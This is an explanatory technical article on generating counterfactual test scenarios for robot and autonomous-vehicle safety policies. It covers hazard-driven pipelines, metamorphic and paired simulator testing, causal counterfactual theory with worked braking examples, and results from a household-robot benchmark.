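# Counterfactual Scenario Generation for Testing Robot Safety Policies

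## What is altered and what is tested

Counterfactual scenario generation tests whether a robot behaves safely. A tester takes a situation that contains a hazard, changes part of it, and checks whether the robot still does the safe thing. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a simple case in which a humanoid robot helps kindergarten teachers and must place anything it puts on a table at least 10 cm from the edge. This margin allows for children running past, leaning on tables and grabbing at things.

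Suppose the robot has put a can down 12 cm from the edge and nothing has gone wrong. A tester can keep the danger (a can that might fall on a child) and change what surrounds it:

- A smaller table. If the table is narrower than 20 cm, no spot on it satisfies the rule, and the robot has to put the can somewhere else or keep hold of it.
- Dimmer light. The right spot is where it was before, but the robot may now misjudge where the table ends.
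- A heavier can. Weight plays no part in the rule, though a full can does more harm than an empty one when it lands on somebody.
- A child who runs into the table. The can may slide off even though the robot put it in a permitted place.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose varying table size, lighting and weight in simulation, and they treat the running child as a separate hazard. The child also tests whether the safety rule itself is adequate. If the robot sets the can down 6 cm from the table edge because the light is poor, it has broken a sensible rule. If a child knocks off a can that stood 12 cm from the edge, the robot followed the rule, but the required margin was too small. Retraining the robot helps only with the first kind of failure.

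### The terms

A scenario consists of the scene, the robot's task, and what the people and objects do over time. For self-driving cars, *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides a scenario into the static environment (roads, signs, traffic lights), the initial condition of everything that moves, and how those things then behave.

*Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) defines scenarios, hazards and safety rules formally. A scenario is a finite sequence of states $c = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ in which the system can move from each state to the next. A hazard is a function $h$ with $h(s) = 1$ for dangerous states and 0 for the rest. A safety rule is a function $r$ with $r(s) = 1$ for states that comply and 0 for the rest. A scenario is hazardous if $h(s) = 1$ for at least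 one of its states, and it violates the rule if $r(s) = 0$ for at least one. The definition of a violation doesn't specify who caused it, so, read literally, it counts the bumped can as a violation of the 10 cm rule because the can crosses the forbidden strip on its way off the table.

The safety policy is whatever decides how the robot acts around a hazard. It can be a written rule, such as the 10 cm rule, or a learned controller, such as a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can also be a filter that overrides a controller. In the kindergarten example, the filter is a trained model that finds the table edge and cancels any placement too close to it.

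Filters differ in what they check and how they intervene. In *Tripwire* (2026), a check on the camera image stops the robot arm when a hand reaches toward it, and the arm resumes once no hand has been in view for two seconds. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) steers an arm around objects the user has named, such as a wine bottle or a book. In *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a separate vision-language model checks the scene about every 20 steps and either passes on the controller's action or makes the robot hold still instead.

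The form of a safety policy determines what a tester can check. A tester can compare a written rule with the positions in a simulator. A learned controller has no written rule to check against, so the tester can assess only its behaviour. A filter adds its own errors, and Chen and colleagues found that their filter missed the same kinds of cases as the model doing the judging.

A tester starts from an original scenario, which is a recorded or simulated situation, and creates a counterfactual variant by changing chosen conditions and holding the rest fixed. (Causal theory has a stricter sense of "counterfactual", in which even the unobserved details of the original event carry over.) In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a household robot policy on pairs of simulated episodes that share the task, instruction, layout, starting state and time limit, and differ in one factor,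 such as lighting. They also had to start both runs from the same random seed, because the controller draws random numbers as it acts and its actions did not repeat without a shared seed.

Nominal conditions are the ordinary ones a policy was trained for. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was built or tested on and those it is used in. A variant need not involve a shift. For example, a slightly darker room may still be well within the range of lighting the robot saw in training. If the policy passes on such a variant, that is evidence of how it behaves under nominal conditions and little else.

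### Altering the situation and altering the robot

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) uses a traffic simulator in which two inputs completely determine the outcome: the planner, which is the software that picks the car's next move, and the scenario, which is everything else. This division helps separate two questions that the literature calls "counterfactual". Testers can change the scenario and keep the planner to find out whether the same robot would stay safe in a different situation, or change the planner and keep the scenario to find out whether a different robot or driver would have avoided a given accident.

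Wang and colleagues use "counterfactual pairs" in the former sense. *CrashAgent* (2025) reconstructs crashes from US crash reports, and in its counterfactual scenarios the car under study behaves differently and avoids the collision. Similarly, Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) replaces human drivers with Waymo's software in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes. A good result is evidence about the software in those particular crashes, but doesn't show what would have happened if the road had been wet.

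When testers alter situations to test a robot, they still need to ask whether different driving could have prevented a crash. A search program that controls the other cars can nearly always produce a crash, for example by having a truck swerve across the road one car length ahead of the robot. Such a crash shouldn't count against the robot if nothing it could have done would have helped. Testers therefore look for avoidable failures, which the robot could have prevented by taking a different, physically possible action.

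Nishiyama and colleagues test whether a collision was avoidable by rewinding the simulation from the crash by the car's minimum reaction time, then running it forward again with a change to the car. In one version, an optimiser searches for other settings of the same planner that avoid the crash. In the other, a separately trained collision-avoiding agent takes over. A run that avoids the crash shows that it was avoidable, at least in the simulator. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the crash was unavoidable, since the optimiser may have missed the right settings and the substitute agent may drive poorly.

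Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, have a cheaper check that needs no second run. They look at the two seconds before impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ m},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a = 6.5$ m/s² an assumed maximum braking rate. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) that comes to about 19 m. Ghazal and colleagues picked these numbers themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. That seems right. Whether a fast car can make use of 5 m beside it depends on its steering and its tyres, and neither enters the calculation.

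Regulators ask a version of the same question, with a human driver as the substitute. A proposed UN regulation barred automated cars from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) quantifies "preventable" by using simulations to estimate how likely a skilled and attentive human driver would be to crash in the same scenario. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that require driving at least as good as a competent human's, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

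### Changes to ignore and changes to heed

Dimming the lights over the kindergarten table doesn't change what the robot should do, but putting a person's hand next to an object it is about to grab does. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested such a case. It used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, and a video model to predict what would happen when the robot's controller acted there. The instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a hand lay close to the block. In the predicted video, the robot went for the block and touched the hand, and it did the same when researchers rebuilt the scene with real props.

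A policy can therefore fail by reacting to a change that should make no difference, or by continuing as before when a change should make it stop. Tests that vary only the lighting won't reveal the second kind of failure, such as a robot that ignores hands.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, turn this into a procedure. They compare the gripper's path before and after a change by measuring the largest gap between the two paths when their points are matched in order. Replacing a verb with a synonym, changing the brightness, or adding an object well away from the target should leave the path nearly the same. Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the path by at least some minimum amount. Moving the target should change the path roughly in proportion, since too small a change means the robot did not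 notice the move and too large a change means it overreacted.

The experiments covered 9,320 such pairs, run in simulation on five vision-language-action policies, always starting from a task the robot had completed. With the tolerance set at 0.2 m, irrelevant objects and negated instructions were among the changes that most often produced the wrong response, so both kinds of failure are common in these policies. The path comparison caught 1,991 cases that the usual task-completion check missed, while that check caught 1,776 that the path comparison missed.

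It is less clear how much of this bears on safety. A gripper that takes a path 25 cm to the left and harms nothing has violated the expected relation without endangering anyone, and Valle and colleagues themselves treat violations as potential faults. A path can also change by the expected amount and still pass through somebody's hand, which worries readers of such scores less often but matters more.

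Some variants remove the hazard. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) includes tasks that call for a careful route, such as moving a coffee cup next to a laptop, and tasks the robot should refuse, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. It also includes safe versions of such scenes, with a different object or layout. The safe versions expose overprotective robots, such as one that does perfectly on the microwave task only because it refuses everything.

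Another problem with refusals, Chen and colleagues point out, is that a robot that fails to carry out a dangerous instruction may have recognised the danger or may just be clumsy. To distinguish the two, they build paired scenarios that require the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stovetop. A robot gets credit for avoiding the stovetop only if it can complete the tray task.

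### Why testers generate scenarios

There are too few records of real accidents to provide enough test scenarios. Ding and colleagues explain that cars crash so rarely relative to how much they drive that collected driving data contains very few dangerous moments, such as a child running into the lane after a ball. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, was built because robot recordings have the same gap and staging the events physically is unsafe or impractical. Props are only partly useful, because a fake hand can show whether the gripper makes contact but not how a frightened person would pull away.

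Listing every dangerous combination in advance does not work either. Dorofeev and colleagues treat objects, robot actions, surroundings and human behaviour as separate dimensions and multiply the number of options in each. With 30 objects, 5 kinds of action, 10 lighting conditions and 10 things a person might do, there are only 15,000 scenarios, and a simulator could run them all. But when a scene contains ten objects with 20 possible positions each, there are about 10 trillion layouts. Most are harmless, and the dangerous ones tend to involve several small problems at once. In their example, a cup falls because the robot slightly misjudged the edge, the surface was slippery and somebody bumped the table.

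Odinokov and Yavorskiy's answer is to let a list of hazards decide what to vary. Their pipeline has five steps, here with the kindergarten filled in:

1. Declare the assets, meaning everything worth protecting: children, staff, the robot, the furniture, the school's reputation. Nobody may filter or rank the list at this stage.
2. List the exposure modes, the ways each asset could come to harm. A child might be exposed to a falling object, a spill, or a collision on suddenly reaching out.
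3. Turn each exposure into hazard scenarios with a cause and an effect, such as a robot that leaves a can 2 cm from the edge, or a child who bumps the table.
4. Build a simulated copy of the room, vary the conditions, and label each result as a safe placement or an edge violation.
5. Train models on the labelled scenes to find table edges reliably and to override the planner when a placement would break the rule.

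This is a proposal, and Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiment. The order of the steps is useful because every variant traces back to a harm that somebody wrote down, but a harm that nobody thought of in the first three steps never gets a variant. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also suggest that regulators could use the training data as a test. That would need care, because a robot that passes on scenes it trained on has shown very little about how it would handle new ones.

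Dorofeev and colleagues tested a small part of the idea. They made five simulated videos of a can on a table under different viewpoints and lighting, and trained a model to tell safe placements from unsafe ones. When the model labeled a frame unsafe, it was right 99% of the time, but it detected only 69% of the unsafe frames. They describe the work as ongoing and conclude that learning is manageable once the scenarios are known, and that finding the scenarios is the hard part. They therefore propose a game between a "red team" that invents hazards and a "blue team" that tightens the rules. The can experiment hardly supports the claim that learning is manageable, because the model missed about three in ten unsafe frames even though the scenario was fully known from the start.

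## The causal theory of an altered scenario

A tester who makes the road wet in a recorded scenario and keeps everything else the same has to decide what "everything else" includes. The pedestrian's position should surely stay the same, though the recording may not contain it. It is less clear whether traffic speed should, since drivers slow down in the rain. Causal theory gives testers a precise way to state such choices. It also shows that no number of tests can answer some questions about altered scenarios.

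### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The theory describes a situation with a structural causal model, a tool developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

- background variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model;
- variables $V$, whose values the model works out;
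- a function $v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$ for each variable in $V$, which computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$ and its own background variables $u_i$;
- a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the background variables.

The background variables $U$ are the only source of randomness. Once they have values, the functions determine every other variable. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions and the background variables unchanged.

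Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For crashes on wet roads they are:

1. Association, $P(y \mid x)$. How often do cars crash on the drives that happen to take place on wet roads?
2. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$. How often would they crash if somebody made the road wet?
3. Counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$. Would this particular drive, which took place on a dry road ($x'$) and ended safely ($y'$), have ended in a crash on a wet one?

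The answers can conflict. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% if nobody did. The results differ because doctors give the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease, and nobody without that resistance survives after taking it. At the third level, only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

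*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) applies the distinction to autonomous vehicles. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions. But someone who must vouch for the vehicle needs to know how reducing visibility would affect its safety, which is a question about an intervention.

According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can answer questions at the second level, while the third level requires the functions themselves or some knowledge of their properties. Second-level questions are easy to answer in a simulator, because the tester can set the friction and run the simulation, but third-level questions take more work.

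### Abduction, action and prediction

A car is travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 when a pedestrian steps out and stands still. The car takes 0.5 s to react, brakes as hard as it can and stops 1.7 m short of the pedestrian. Would it have hit the pedestrian if the road had been wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.35?

The distance the car needs is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

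where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g = 9.81$ m/s². Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps:

1. Abduction, which infers the hidden facts of the episode from what the log shows. Suppose the log contains the speed, the reaction time, the braking and the final gap, but not how far away the pedestrian was at the start. On the dry road the car covered 5.0 m while reacting and 7.3 m while braking. With the 1.7 m gap, that puts the pedestrian 14 m ahead.
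2. Action, which changes one condition. The tester sets $\mu$ to 0.35 and leaves the speed, the reaction time and the 14 m alone.
3. Prediction, which recomputes the outcome. The car now needs 5.0 + 14.6 = 19.6 m and has only 14. After the reaction time it has 9 m left for braking, so it hits the pedestrian at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 0.35 \times 9.81 \times 9} \approx 6.2$ m/s.

Abduction can get some hidden facts wrong without changing the prediction. If the true reaction time was 0.8 s, the pedestrian was 17 m away, not 14 m. But the car would still have had 9 m for braking (the 7.3 m it used plus the 1.7 m it had left), so the predicted impact speed would be the same.

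A tester could also skip abduction and draw a fresh scenario with the same car, a wet road and a pedestrian at a new distance. If pedestrians step out anywhere from 5 to 45 m ahead, with all distances equally likely, the car hits the pedestrian in 36% of wet runs and 18% of dry ones. These rates measure how dangerous wet roads are for this car in general, but not what would have happened in the recorded episode. Knowing only that the recorded dry run ended safely rules out distances below 12.3 m, which lowers the chance of a wet crash to 22%. Abduction recovers the actual distance of 14 m, at which the car would have crashed on a wet road.

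If the fresh scenario happens to put the pedestrian 30 m away, the car stops easily on the wet road, but this pass doesn't show that it would have stopped in the recorded episode. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, find that driving world models also replace the recorded episode with a fresh one, by predicting from the start of a log and ignoring what it shows happening later.

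### Why experiments cannot settle every counterfactual

In the stopping example, the tester knows the law of motion and the log pins down the hidden distance. Often a tester has neither.

Suppose a car crashes in half of its dry-road runs and half of its wet-road runs. Half of the pedestrians it meets freeze and half run, but nobody records which. Two models fit these results. In Model A, the car hits the pedestrians who freeze on both kinds of road. In Model B, the tyres grip on a dry road, so the car swerves and hits the pedestrians who run, but on a wet road it slides straight ahead and hits those who freeze.

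| | Pedestrian runs | Pedestrian freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, dry road | safe | crash |
| Model A, wet road | safe | crash |
| Model B, dry road | crash | safe |
| Model B, wet road | safe | crash |

Both models predict a 50% crash rate on each surface, so no number of dry and wet runs can distinguish them. But they disagree about whether a dry run that ended safely would also have ended safely on a wet road. Under Model A, the pedestrian must have run, so the car would have been safe on a wet road too. Under Model B, the pedestrian must have frozen, so the car would certainly have crashed.

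Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical version in which a patient took a treatment and died. They give two models that predict identical results in a randomised trial, but the patient would have lived without the treatment in one and died anyway in the other. They also prove that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that experiments determine all its counterfactuals is zero. The exceptions include models in which the recorded variables fully determine the outcome.

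These exceptions suggest recording more data. If the tester logs whether each pedestrian froze, a few dry runs are enough to distinguish Model A from Model B. Simulators can log everything they compute, but a real street will usually have some relevant factor that nobody measured.

The theorem also doesn't give the distance between the possible answers, which is sometimes small. Suppose the car crashes in 1% of dry runs and 60% of wet ones. Out of 100 runs, 99 are safe on the dry road, and the other run accounts for at most one of the 60 wet crashes. So 59 or 60 of the 99 safe runs would have crashed in the wet, whichever model is right. The range is widest when both crash rates are 50%, as in Models A and B. Then anywhere from none to all of the safe dry runs would have crashed in the wet, depending on the model.

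How much the difference between Models A and B matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to allow the car on wet roads needs the crash rate, which is the same in both models. The models differ on individual episodes, which matter when investigators ask what caused an incident. They also differ in paired tests, where a simulator that follows Model A would show no run changing its outcome when the road gets wet, and one that follows Model B would show every run changing.

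### Assumptions that pick an answer

To answer a counterfactual question anyway, a tester has to add an assumption that they cannot check against the data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) starts from a common one, monotonicity. For the car, monotonicity means that if wet roads cause at least as many crashes as dry roads overall, then a wet road never prevents a crash in any single episode. This rules out Model B. The assumption is plausible for braking, where less grip never helps, but less plausible for swerving.

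Monotonicity covers only two outcomes, such as crash and no crash. For longer lists Oberst and Sontag propose "counterfactual stability". Under this condition, a different outcome can replace the recorded one only if the change raised its probability relative to that of the recorded one. They then give a specific model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model, in which the outcome is

$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

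Here $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$, and each $g_j$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The $g_j$ are the hidden facts of the episode. Abduction draws values of $g_j$ that are consistent with the recorded outcome. The action step replaces each $p_j$ with its probability in the altered scenario, and prediction selects the outcome that now has the largest sum.

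Suppose that on a dry road the car stops in 50% of encounters, swerves clear in 30% and hits the pedestrian in 20%, and that on a wet road the figures are 25%, 25% and 50%. In the recorded encounter, the road was dry and the car swerved clear. The Gumbel-max model then gives a 71% chance that the car would have swerved clear on a wet road and a 29% chance that it would have hit the pedestrian. The chance of a stop is zero because the wet road reduces the probability of stopping by a larger proportion than the probability of swerving clear.

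The 29% depends heavily on the choice of model. Experiments alone would allow any figure from 0 to 100%, and counterfactual stability alone allows anything from 17% to 100%. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their mechanism from others with the same outcome probabilities.

In their own experiment, they simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid the blood sugar readings and diabetes diagnoses, and used the remaining data to learn both a model of the disease and a treatment policy. The policy performed worse than the simulated doctors, but both the standard estimates and the counterfactual estimate rated it better. The counterfactual runs also identified the 10% of patients who had died but who, according to the learned model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Examining one of these patients showed that the policy wrongly stopped treatment while the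 patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A counterfactual is as wrong as the model that produced it, but it can help a reviewer choose which cases to inspect.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) takes its assumption from physics. In its example, an unseen current pushes a boat off course, and the method estimates where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. It does this by adding the difference between a learned model's predictions for the two headings to the observed position. The result is exact if the effects of the heading and the current simply add up. For smooth motion over a short time step $h$ it is nearly exact, with a squared error that shrinks as $h^2$ relative to the variance that the disturbance causes. On four simulated systems, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true outcomes with the correction, compared with 38–46%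 without it.

The method can fail when the disturbance scales the robot's command, as a worn motor does, and when objects come into contact. Many robot safety tests are about contact. A gripper that touches a hand follows almost the same path as one that passes 1 mm away, but the person's next movement will be quite different.

### What a shared random seed settles

Simulators seem to avoid these problems, because a tester can run the original and the variant with the same random numbers, as Wang and colleagues did with their household robot. Testers usually do this by starting both runs from the same seed, which makes the random number generator produce the same sequence.

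That may not be enough. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, point out that a random number's place in the sequence determines what the simulator uses it for. In their epidemiology example, a simulated vaccine has no effect, but the program draws one extra random number per vaccinated person to check whether it worked. Every later event then gets a number that would otherwise have been used for something else, and the epidemic takes a different course. The same could happen in a driving simulator if a wet road makes the program draw a number for skidding just before it decides whether the pedestrian freezes.

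Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a fixed label for the event, $U_e = g(s, \text{event}_e)$, so that extra draws elsewhere don't change it. Their placebo vaccine can also be used to check the alignment. If a change that should do nothing alters the outcome, the random numbers no longer match between the two runs, though identical outcomes don't prove that they do match.

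Properly matching the random numbers shows the tester what the simulator's model implies about this episode, but the real world may follow another model. Suppose two simulators draw a number $U$ between 0 and 1, and both produce a crash on a dry road when $U < 0.5$. On a wet road, the first produces a crash when $U < 0.5$ and the second when $U \geq 0.5$. A seed that gives $U = 0.8$ produces a safe dry run in both, but a safe wet run in the first and a crash in the second. Each result is repeatable. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the same point about simulated copies of real individuals: the shared random draw encodes the simulator's assumption about how the two outcomes are related, and nobody can observe that relationship in the real world.

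### Isolated and realistic changes

So far the road has become wet and nothing else has changed. On a real wet day it is probably raining, which also slows the traffic and makes pedestrians harder to see. The stopping example gives quite different results depending on how much of this the tester includes:

| Variant | Speed | Friction | Pedestrian detected at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dry run | 10 m/s | 0.70 | 14 m | stops 1.7 m short |
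| Wet road only | 10 m/s | 0.35 | 14 m | hits at 6.2 m/s |
| Wet road, slower traffic | 8 m/s | 0.35 | 14 m | stops 0.7 m short |
| Rain, with slower traffic and poorer visibility | 8 m/s | 0.35 | 11 m | hits at 4.0 m/s |

The second row is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so it can change the road surface and things downstream of it, but not the weather, which is upstream. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises an alternative that keeps every causal law in place and changes the earlier conditions that would have had to differ for the road to be wet. Those changes then have other effects too.

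Their numerical example has $X = U_X$, $Y = X + U_Y$ and $Z = X + Y + U_Z$, with observed values $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. Abduction gives $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. If an intervention sets $Y$ to 3, then $X$ stays at 1 and $Z$ becomes 3. If the change in $Y$ must instead come from its causes, many combinations of changes in $X$ and $U_Y$ could produce it. A change in $U_Y$ alone also gives $Z = 3$, a change in $X$ alone gives $Z = 4$, and an even split between them gives $Z = 3.5$. The result for a wet road also depends on the cause. A burst water main wets the road without affecting visibility, so it gives much the same result as the intervention, while rain gives a different one.

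Testers can also mix the two approaches, as in the third row of the table. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

Both kinds of variant are useful. The isolated change shows that friction alone is enough to turn this stop into a crash, which an engineer needs to know to fix the car. The realistic change is closer to the distribution shift the car will meet in use, but if the car fails, the tester can't tell from that run whether the tyres or the camera caused the failure. To build the realistic variant, the tester also needs to know how conditions change together. If traffic in the rain slows to 9 m/s instead of 8, the impact speed in the last row rises from 4.0 to 6.0 m/s. A pass or a failure on a wet road alone therefore shouldn't count as a result about rain.

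### Causal confusion

Isolated changes can also show what a learned policy responds to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A neural network learns to drive by copying a human driver, from camera images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light won't come on until the network brakes. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

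More information makes the first network worse, but ordinary testing would not reveal this, because the light still predicts braking in recordings the network was not trained on. The light stops predicting braking only when the network is driving, since its actions then determine its next inputs.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared driving policies with and without access to the car's recent path. The policy with the history predicted the human's actions better on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot, so that comparison is weaker than the averages suggest, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests on simple control tasks and video games.

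Their solution resembles a counterfactual test. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then look for the subset that contains the true causes of the expert's actions. They do this either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by letting the candidates act and comparing the results. Switching the brake light on or off by hand and watching the expert would show at once that the light does not affect the expert's braking.

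Household robots can learn the same habit. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works only while the bowl stays next to the cup.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) produced such a failure on a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The robot needed to pull horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top, but in the training data a white background went together with the horizontal pull. Against a white background, the robot succeeded in only 44% of tests. It often failed because it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%. A rival method that looked for what the failed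 runs had in common attributed the failures to the stacked book. This mistake is easy to make when examining only failures, and a paired test with the same stack of books against a different background would help to avoid it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that collecting more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. A thousand more kitchens with a bowl beside the cup would teach the robot nothing new. Another approach is to change what the policy learns to represent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced the average drop in performance when the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changed.

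Causal confusion gives testers a reason to include variants that look artificial. A realistic variant in which the bowl and the cup move together does not reveal the faulty habit. Whether the habit is dangerous depends on whether the bowl and the cup will ever move separately where the robot works.

### What counts as minimal and plausible

Testers usually want the altered scenario to stay close to the original, so that they can learn about the original situation from a failure. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, train a network to make "minimal and realistic" changes to the image a robot's controller receives. The network has to balance keeping the new image close to the original, making it hard to distinguish from real training images, and getting the controller to produce a chosen result. They call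 a change "realistic" if somebody could plausibly make it in the real environment, such as by moving an obstacle. They propose measuring a controller's robustness by how large a change is needed to make it fail.

The weak point is how to measure the size of a change. Dimming the lights changes every pixel in an image, while a fingertip at the edge of the gripper changes very few. A search for the smallest change in pixels could therefore rank the fingertip as the smaller change, although it matters far more for safety.

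Measuring physical conditions instead of pixels helps, but the conditions come in different units. In the stopping example, each of these changes is just enough to use up the 1.7 m margin:

- friction falls from 0.70 to 0.57;
- the reaction time rises from 0.50 to 0.67 s;
- the speed rises from 10 to 10.9 m/s;
- the pedestrian steps out 1.7 m closer.

To say which change is smallest, the tester needs a common scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss one option, comparing each change with how much that condition normally varies. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for friction and 0.1 s for reaction time, the friction change is 1.3 standard deviations and the reaction time change is 1.7, so the slippery road is the smaller change. Other standard deviations could reverse the order. They also suggest weighting each altered world by its probability, which favours ordinary conditions over strange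 ones that are close to the original scenario.

A crash caused by a combination of changes can be even nearer to the original scenario. With a friction of 0.61 and a reaction time of 0.57 s, the car needs slightly more than 14 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. Neither change alone would cause a crash, so a tester who changes one condition at a time would miss this one. If the two conditions vary independently, the combination is only about 1.1 standard deviations from the original. This fits the claim by Dorofeev and colleagues that dangerous scenarios tend to involve several small problems at once.

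## Simulator experiments that change one condition at a time

In a simulator, a tester can put a robot back into exactly the same situation, change one thing and run it again. The idea comes from software testing, where testers have used metamorphic testing since the late 1990s for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, a tester may not know sin(1.2) to ten decimal places, but it has to equal sin(π − 1.2), so a program that returns two clearly different values has a bug. Valle and colleagues apply metamorphic testing to robot arms. Nobody can write down the one correct path for a robot arm washing a lettuce, but a tester can compare its runs in a bright kitchen and a slightly darker one.

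### How a paired test works

RoboCasa-Shift, the household benchmark by Wang and colleagues, applies the method to GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action policy from Nvidia. The test has five steps:

1. Choose tasks that the robot can already do. Wang and colleagues fixed a list of 16 kitchen tasks and gave the policy ten ordinary attempts at each. They dropped every task with three or fewer successes, extended the others to 20 attempts, and kept those with at least 12 successes. Four tasks passed: putting a pan in to soak, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing a lettuce.
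2. Fix the changes and their severity before the policy meets them. The light drops to 80%, 60% or 40% of normal. The external cameras turn by up to 2°, 6° or 10°. The robot starts roughly 2, 5 or 10 cm out of place and facing slightly the wrong way. The camera images get more and more blurred.
3. Save 20 starting states for each task, each with a random seed for the policy.
4. From every starting state, run one clean episode and twelve altered ones (four changes at three severities), with the same seed each time.
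5. Compare each altered run with its own clean run.

That makes 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 runs. Fixing the severities first matters because a tester who adjusts them after seeing results can produce almost any conclusion. Wang and colleagues checked their severities on 156 rendered starting scenes without running the policy. For the camera and the starting position, they used the same random shift at all three levels and only scaled it up.

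The screening in the first step matters because a change in conditions can hardly lower the success rate of a robot that already fails. Of two other policies, SmolVLA succeeded in only 1 of 40 clean attempts at the four tasks and π0 in only 2 of 40, so Wang and colleagues did not test them further. All the results below therefore come from one policy on four tasks, and they do not show how changes would affect that policy on the twelve tasks where it was less reliable.

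### What the pairs show

GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59 of the 80 clean episodes. The table gives the number of successes after each change. The first number in brackets is how many episodes went from success to failure, and the second is how many went from failure to success.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 58 (7, 6) | 61 (5, 7) | 57 (10, 8) |
| Turned cameras | 59 (4, 4) | 44 (21, 6) | 48 (18, 7) |
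| Shifted starting position | 53 (14, 8) | 47 (19, 7) | 38 (24, 3) |
| Blur | 44 (22, 7) | 18 (44, 3) | 0 (59, 0) |

The mildest camera change left the success rate unchanged, although 8 of the 80 episodes changed outcome. Four must therefore have gone from success to failure and four from failure to success. A tester who compared only the two success rates would have seen no effect.

The eight changes are harder to interpret. A small difference in the image slightly alters the robot's movement, which alters the next image, so even a harmless change can make an episode fail if it was already close to failing. A useful baseline would be to rerun the same scenes with a different policy seed and count how many outcomes change. If about eight did, turning the cameras by 2° would be no more disruptive than changing the seed.

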